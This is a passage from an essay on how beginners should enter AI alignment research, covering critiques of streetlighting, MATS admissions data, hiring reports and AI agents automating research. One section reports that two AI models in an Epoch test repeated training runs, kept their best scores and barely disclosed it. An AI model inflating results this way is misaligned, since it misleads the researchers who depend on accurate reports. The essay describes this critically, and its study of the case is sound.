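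He thinks people stop flinching when they can see a way to begin, and in his experience physicists often can. He puts the necessary level of ability and technical knowledge at roughly "physics postdoc", though he doesn't care about the degree and has only an undergraduate one. He blames the field's recruiting, which in his view has relied too much on university effective altruism clubs full of fairly typical science and engineering students. He says he tried training people instead and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study".

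That conclusion comes from someone with relevant experience, but he doesn't say how many people he trained, for how long, or how he judged the results. He later clarified that he values physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He thinks people can in principle learn most of it on their own, though those who try often run out of motivation. He suggests that people practise solving new problems by choosing interesting ones, preferably outside AI.

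A physics PhD student replied to the post to ask how to get involved. They were willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions while they learned, but the only route they knew of was MATS, which they feared would lead to streetlighting. Someone advised them to think the problem through from scratch and talk to other physicists. Even someone close to Wentworth's bar may have trouble finding a place to start.

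Later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed about its value. One thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of work where progress is possible. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about several checkable claims, including the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Another disliked his speculation about other researchers' motives and found "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting solution. A third found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

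Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who agreed that a lot of current work is streetlighting, compared the situation with the history of language models. For years, critics said that neural networks only imitated understanding and that making them larger wasn't progress. They were wrong, and many academics ignored or disliked the papers that turned out to matter most. Wentworth answered that he objected to bad work being the most popular, not to the amount of it, since every field has bad work. He also made an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

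A reply from the MATS side defended "iterators", MATS's name for researchers who make progress through rapid experiments. It argued that Wentworth was far too confident that work on debate and latent knowledge leads nowhere. Theorists can show that a problem has no efficient general solution even though practical cases are solvable, as with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The reply cited a paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. By this reasoning, researchers who give up at the first theoretical objection are also flinching.

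The reply also said that good iterators should be able to find flaws in a proposal on paper, and praised the workshops Wentworth had run at MATS to teach this. It recommended that newcomers learn the theoretical criticisms and then run the experiments anyway. This advice depends on combining several imperfect methods until AI systems are safe enough to help with the rest of the research, a strategy Wentworth rejects. A beginner who expects that strategy to work has much less reason to spend years on mathematics first.

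### When mathematics is the streetlight

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of alignment, thinks mathematicians can make the same mistake. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he warns that anyone who talks only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will be searching only where it is easy to look. He thinks minds are large and strange, and that researchers have to ask questions that don't yet have a precise form, such as what values are.

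In the comments, he compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likens much current alignment research to drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy and eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He thinks there is probably a better approach that nobody has found, but admits this is a guess.

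He therefore recommends that beginners take perhaps five complete proposals for safe, useful AI and work out why each one fails, then do the same with one or two proposals of their own. He wants them to do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He prefers complete proposals because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another. He also recommends reading very little of the alignment literature, since it hasn't solved the problem or even stated it well. Kosoy's complaint about neglected research concerns older fields such as learning theory, so a beginner could follow the advice of both.

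Benson-Tilsen says his guide isn't for people who mainly want a job. He wrote it in a day, without giving evidence, and doesn't especially recommend this work, because he thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important. He has suggested to about ten people that they take some other job and spend five hours a week on alignment from scratch, doing more if they make progress. He doesn't know how well this has worked, and suspects that people usually adopt their employer's opinions instead. He thinks a better test would be to pay newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation, but that is expensive.

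People who work this way can go wrong for a long time without noticing, as Perez's argument for quick feedback would predict. One critic of *The Field of AI Alignment* quoted Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, on how bad people are at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The critic thought Wentworth had avoided this problem.

Two commenters then argued over Wentworth's theory that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because the world lends itself to certain summaries. One thought it was at least partly grounded, and pointed to an experiment suggesting that different neural networks represent even unfamiliar data in similar ways. The other accepted that the mathematics might be right, but thought it extremely unlikely that advanced AI systems would rely on those shared concepts enough for people to find an AI's goal and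 replace it. Mathematics alone won't settle whether they would, because that depends on how the systems turn out to work.

Kosoy includes experiments in her plan for this reason. She agrees with Wentworth that the field needs a separate community that avoids streetlighting, but she defines its work as mathematical theory and experiments that test the theorists' hypotheses and produce the data they most need. She considers both parts more or less necessary, but not sufficient even together.

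## Evidence on skills, jobs and automation

If alignment needs both mathematics and experiments, as Vanessa Kosoy thinks, it matters less which one a beginner learns first, provided that skill in one carries over to the other. Some evidence on this comes from the way MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. For those who passed a first screen, language models graded the application materials, and MATS combined the grades of empirical applicants into one score:

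- score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore made up 7% of the score (0.35 × 0.20), compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering. About the top 600 people could then apply to individual streams, which ranked the applicants they wanted.

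### Which streams wanted mathematicians

The mentors' own choices didn't always follow that formula. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* uses logistic regression to estimate how each grade affected the odds that at least one stream of a given kind ranked an applicant, with the other grades held fixed. The results for mathematics were:

| Kind of stream | Applicants | Ranked | Coefficient for mathematics | Odds multiplied by |
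|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 604 | 41 | +1.16 | 3.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 699 | 60 | −0.11 | 0.9 |
| AI control and oversight | 627 | 59 | +0.15 | 1.2 |

The last column gives the effect of a mathematics grade one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average applicant and one in the top sixth. That difference would raise a 7% chance of a ranking from an interpretability stream to about 19%. For interpretability, mathematics had a larger coefficient than research skills (+0.81) and a far larger one than software engineering (+0.09). For control and oversight, software engineering (+0.49) and soft skills (+0.46) had the largest coefficients.

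"Empirical work" may be too broad a category for advice about mathematics. Someone who plans to work on interpretability seems to have a better reason to study mathematics early than someone who wants to build capability tests.

The analysis is a weak basis for anything more precise. It has no named author, and one of its takeaways is that control streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, although the coefficient in its table is slightly positive. Interpretability streams ranked only 41 people, and the regression covers just 325 of the 604 applicants because it leaves out anyone with a missing grade. It also leaves out Neel Nanda's stream, which selects separately. A language model graded mathematics from each application, so the grade may partly reflect something else that mentors liked, such as a physics degree.

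Mentors can also be wrong about who will do well. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compares earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, helped predict admission but had almost no correlation with the ratings in three successive cohorts. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, in samples of 37 to 58 fellows.

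Coding may still matter, since most people who got in could probably code well already, leaving little variation for the test to measure. Similarly, if interpretability mentors mostly take strong mathematicians, their fellows' results can't show how weaker ones would have done. Applicants' publication records predicted both mentors' ratings and later publications more consistently than the coding test did. That slightly favours finishing a piece of research, of whatever kind, over preparing for longer.

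### Iterators and connectors

The evidence on whether running experiments prepares people for more conceptual work is mostly testimony. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others about the people they needed. In the resulting report, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) described three types of researcher. Iterators advance through rapid experiments, and Ethan Perez is the main example. Connectors link experiments to theory through original concepts. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

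Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, differ from other researchers in that they choose experiments based on their own theories. Most connectors can design and run experiments, so the type doesn't correspond to agent foundations.

The report concluded that iterators with enough experience often fit well in connector roles, which supports the view that people can begin with experiments and move towards ideas later. But the interviewees repeatedly said that connectors also need people to argue with regularly about their ideas, because study and experiments alone don't fully develop their conceptual skills. Working alone is therefore equally a problem whether someone uses textbooks or a language model.

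Employers in 2024 mostly wanted iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to clear it. Small organisations usually existed to pursue one founder's ideas and had little use for another person with a vision. One interviewee said their organisation would take on another "big ideas" person only if the ideas were really good, because many such people didn't have very good ones. Even funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few existing directions to many new ones.

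The two types also took very different amounts of time to become useful. An inexperienced iterator could contribute to a team with a lot of experiments to run, although someone from outside the field might first need six months or more of training. Connectors had to learn many conceptual models before they produced much, and they had few results to show in the meantime. Yams and colleagues thought the field was probably attracting too many inexperienced connectors for the jobs and funding available. They believed there were few opportunities for theory that doesn't build on current AI methods, a category that includes most agent foundations work.

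A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because someone with a new agenda may have to found an organisation. The interviewers replied that they had deliberately said little about founding organisations. Their interviews are better evidence about who could get a job in 2024 than about what alignment needed.

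### Fewer openings for beginners

For an updated report on talent needs, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, added in a comment that the labs expected AI to replace most of an iterator's skills within a few years, and that they were looking for a mixture of the two types, or at least iterators with extreme research taste.

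It would be risky for a student to infer from this that starting on mathematics now will mean graduating into a better market. The 2026 report describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, a higher bar than in the 2024 report, and few people meet it after two years of study. MATS also had not checked how well the 2024 report held up. Teichman's impression was that the types were still sound but the emphasis was shifting.

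The more immediate problem on both paths was that organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired those who needed little supervision. The hiring signal they trusted most was having worked with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who had. Some thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

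MATS's cross-cohort analysis covers a survey of 123 alumni, who credited the programme mainly with giving them connections and a stronger CV, rather than with teaching them skills directly. This gives beginners some practical reason to choose whichever path puts their work in front of people who hire. The survey was opt-in, so it probably over-represents people who did well.

### Getting in as a theorist

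The summer 2026 admissions seem at first to show that theory applicants had nearly the same chances as everyone else. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

| Track chosen | Applied | Ranked by a stream | Offered a place | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, however, and the table counts them under each one. MATS made 126 offers, but the counts for the empirical track (107) and the theory track (36) add up to 143. So at least 17 of the people with offers had chosen both tracks, and at most 19 had chosen theory without the empirical track. Some of those who chose both may have got their places from empirical streams, and their offers would then be weak evidence of demand for theorists.

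Theory applicants were slightly more likely than empirical applicants to be ranked by a stream (10.9% against 8.7%), but only 48% of those ranked received an offer, compared with 73% on the empirical side. The streams that suited theory applicants may have had fewer places. Theory applicants have also often spent years developing the serious mathematical maturity their track requires, so their 5.2% offer rate can't be used to estimate a beginner's chances.

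Applicants with equal chances of admission may still have unequal chances of getting a job. In its call for applications for that summer, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but that figure covers all tracks together. The 2024 interviews suggest that theorists had fewer employers to choose from.

### Experiments run by agents

Employers expect less demand for junior people who mainly run experiments because AI agents have become much better at running them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Part of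 the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Monitoring a training run is the kind of job a team might once have given to its newest member.

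OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued access to the agents. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. A team making that trade for real would presumably cut junior researchers before senior ones.

Agents did much worse at inventing methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to devise a new way of training a model further after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human technique that the models had never seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

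Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless technique look effective. Suppose, for example, that a new technique and the old method both average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs of the new technique will average about 61.5, so a single run of the old method would usually score lower. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

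The evidence is mixed on whether AI is better at carrying out research ideas than at having them. Epoch also tried two newer models that had probably seen the published technique in training, and they still fell short of its results, so execution was a difficulty too. OpenAI researchers credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key ideas for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. One of them had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

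Epoch's test covers a single technique, and such results go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that many tests have an easily checked answer, whereas much research doesn't, and bases its conclusion on two case studies of less tidy problems.

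### Proofs whose ideas came from AI

Choosing mathematical work does not protect beginners from automation. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, mentions that his wife had spent about two years on the problem.

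On the day that paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. So AI can now prove some major results, and software can do much of the checking.

All these problems were stated precisely before any AI system tried them. In agent foundations, finding the precise statement is a large part of the work, and a proof checker doesn't test whether the definitions are well chosen. That leaves theorists a task that these results don't show AI doing. Beginners also get the least feedback on this task, and several years of textbook proofs don't obviously prepare anyone for it.

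Automation may also help theorists, because mistaken definitions are hard to detect. If an AI system can work out a definition's consequences overnight, a beginner might find out the next day that the definition implies something absurd, though they would still have to recognise that it was absurd.

### Practice when the agent does the work

Junior researchers have usually learned by doing the parts of a project their mentors could delegate. Perez's criteria put implementation speed first, and people gained that speed through practice. Agents can now do much of the implementation, and they can prove the small lemmas a theorist might assign to a student.

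This doesn't remove the need for the skill. People MATS interviewed for its 2026 report said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers noticed when the generated code was badly designed and corrected it, while juniors often accepted it and built something that others later had to rewrite. Someone who has never been fooled by a lucky run may likewise believe a write-up like the ones in Epoch's test. On the theory side, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October after a sign error undermined an argument. A reader needs some practice with proofs to catch an error like that.

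Mentors' requests have changed less than the tools. For autumn 2026, MATS still wanted empirical applicants who could code without AI tools, and Anthropic's mentors still wanted fast experimenters. A beginner using AI agents can run more experiments in a week than Perez's collaborators could in 2024, and so gets more practice at choosing the next one. It is unclear whether that makes up for writing less of the code. It probably depends on whether the beginner predicts each result beforehand and investigates surprises, or just forwards the agent's summary to a mentor.

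*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up very little of the work OpenAI researchers delegated to agents by August 2026, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Junior researchers can get real practice from steering agents in this way, provided they know enough to see when an agent has gone wrong.

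The same report describes a change that may be worse for newcomers. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, while colleagues reported that agents were very good at this troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Asking an agent saves everyone time, but a newcomer who takes a bug to a senior colleague may also hear that the experiment isn't worth fixing.

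Madeleine L's *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (2026) reports advice she collected that autumn, mostly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford. She thought it came down to one person's suggestion: "Do things. Ideally with other people." She reasoned that newcomers need to change their views as fast as possible, and other people help with that. The advice applies equally to theory, such as a reading group on fixed point theorems, and to empirical work, such as a weekend of experiments.
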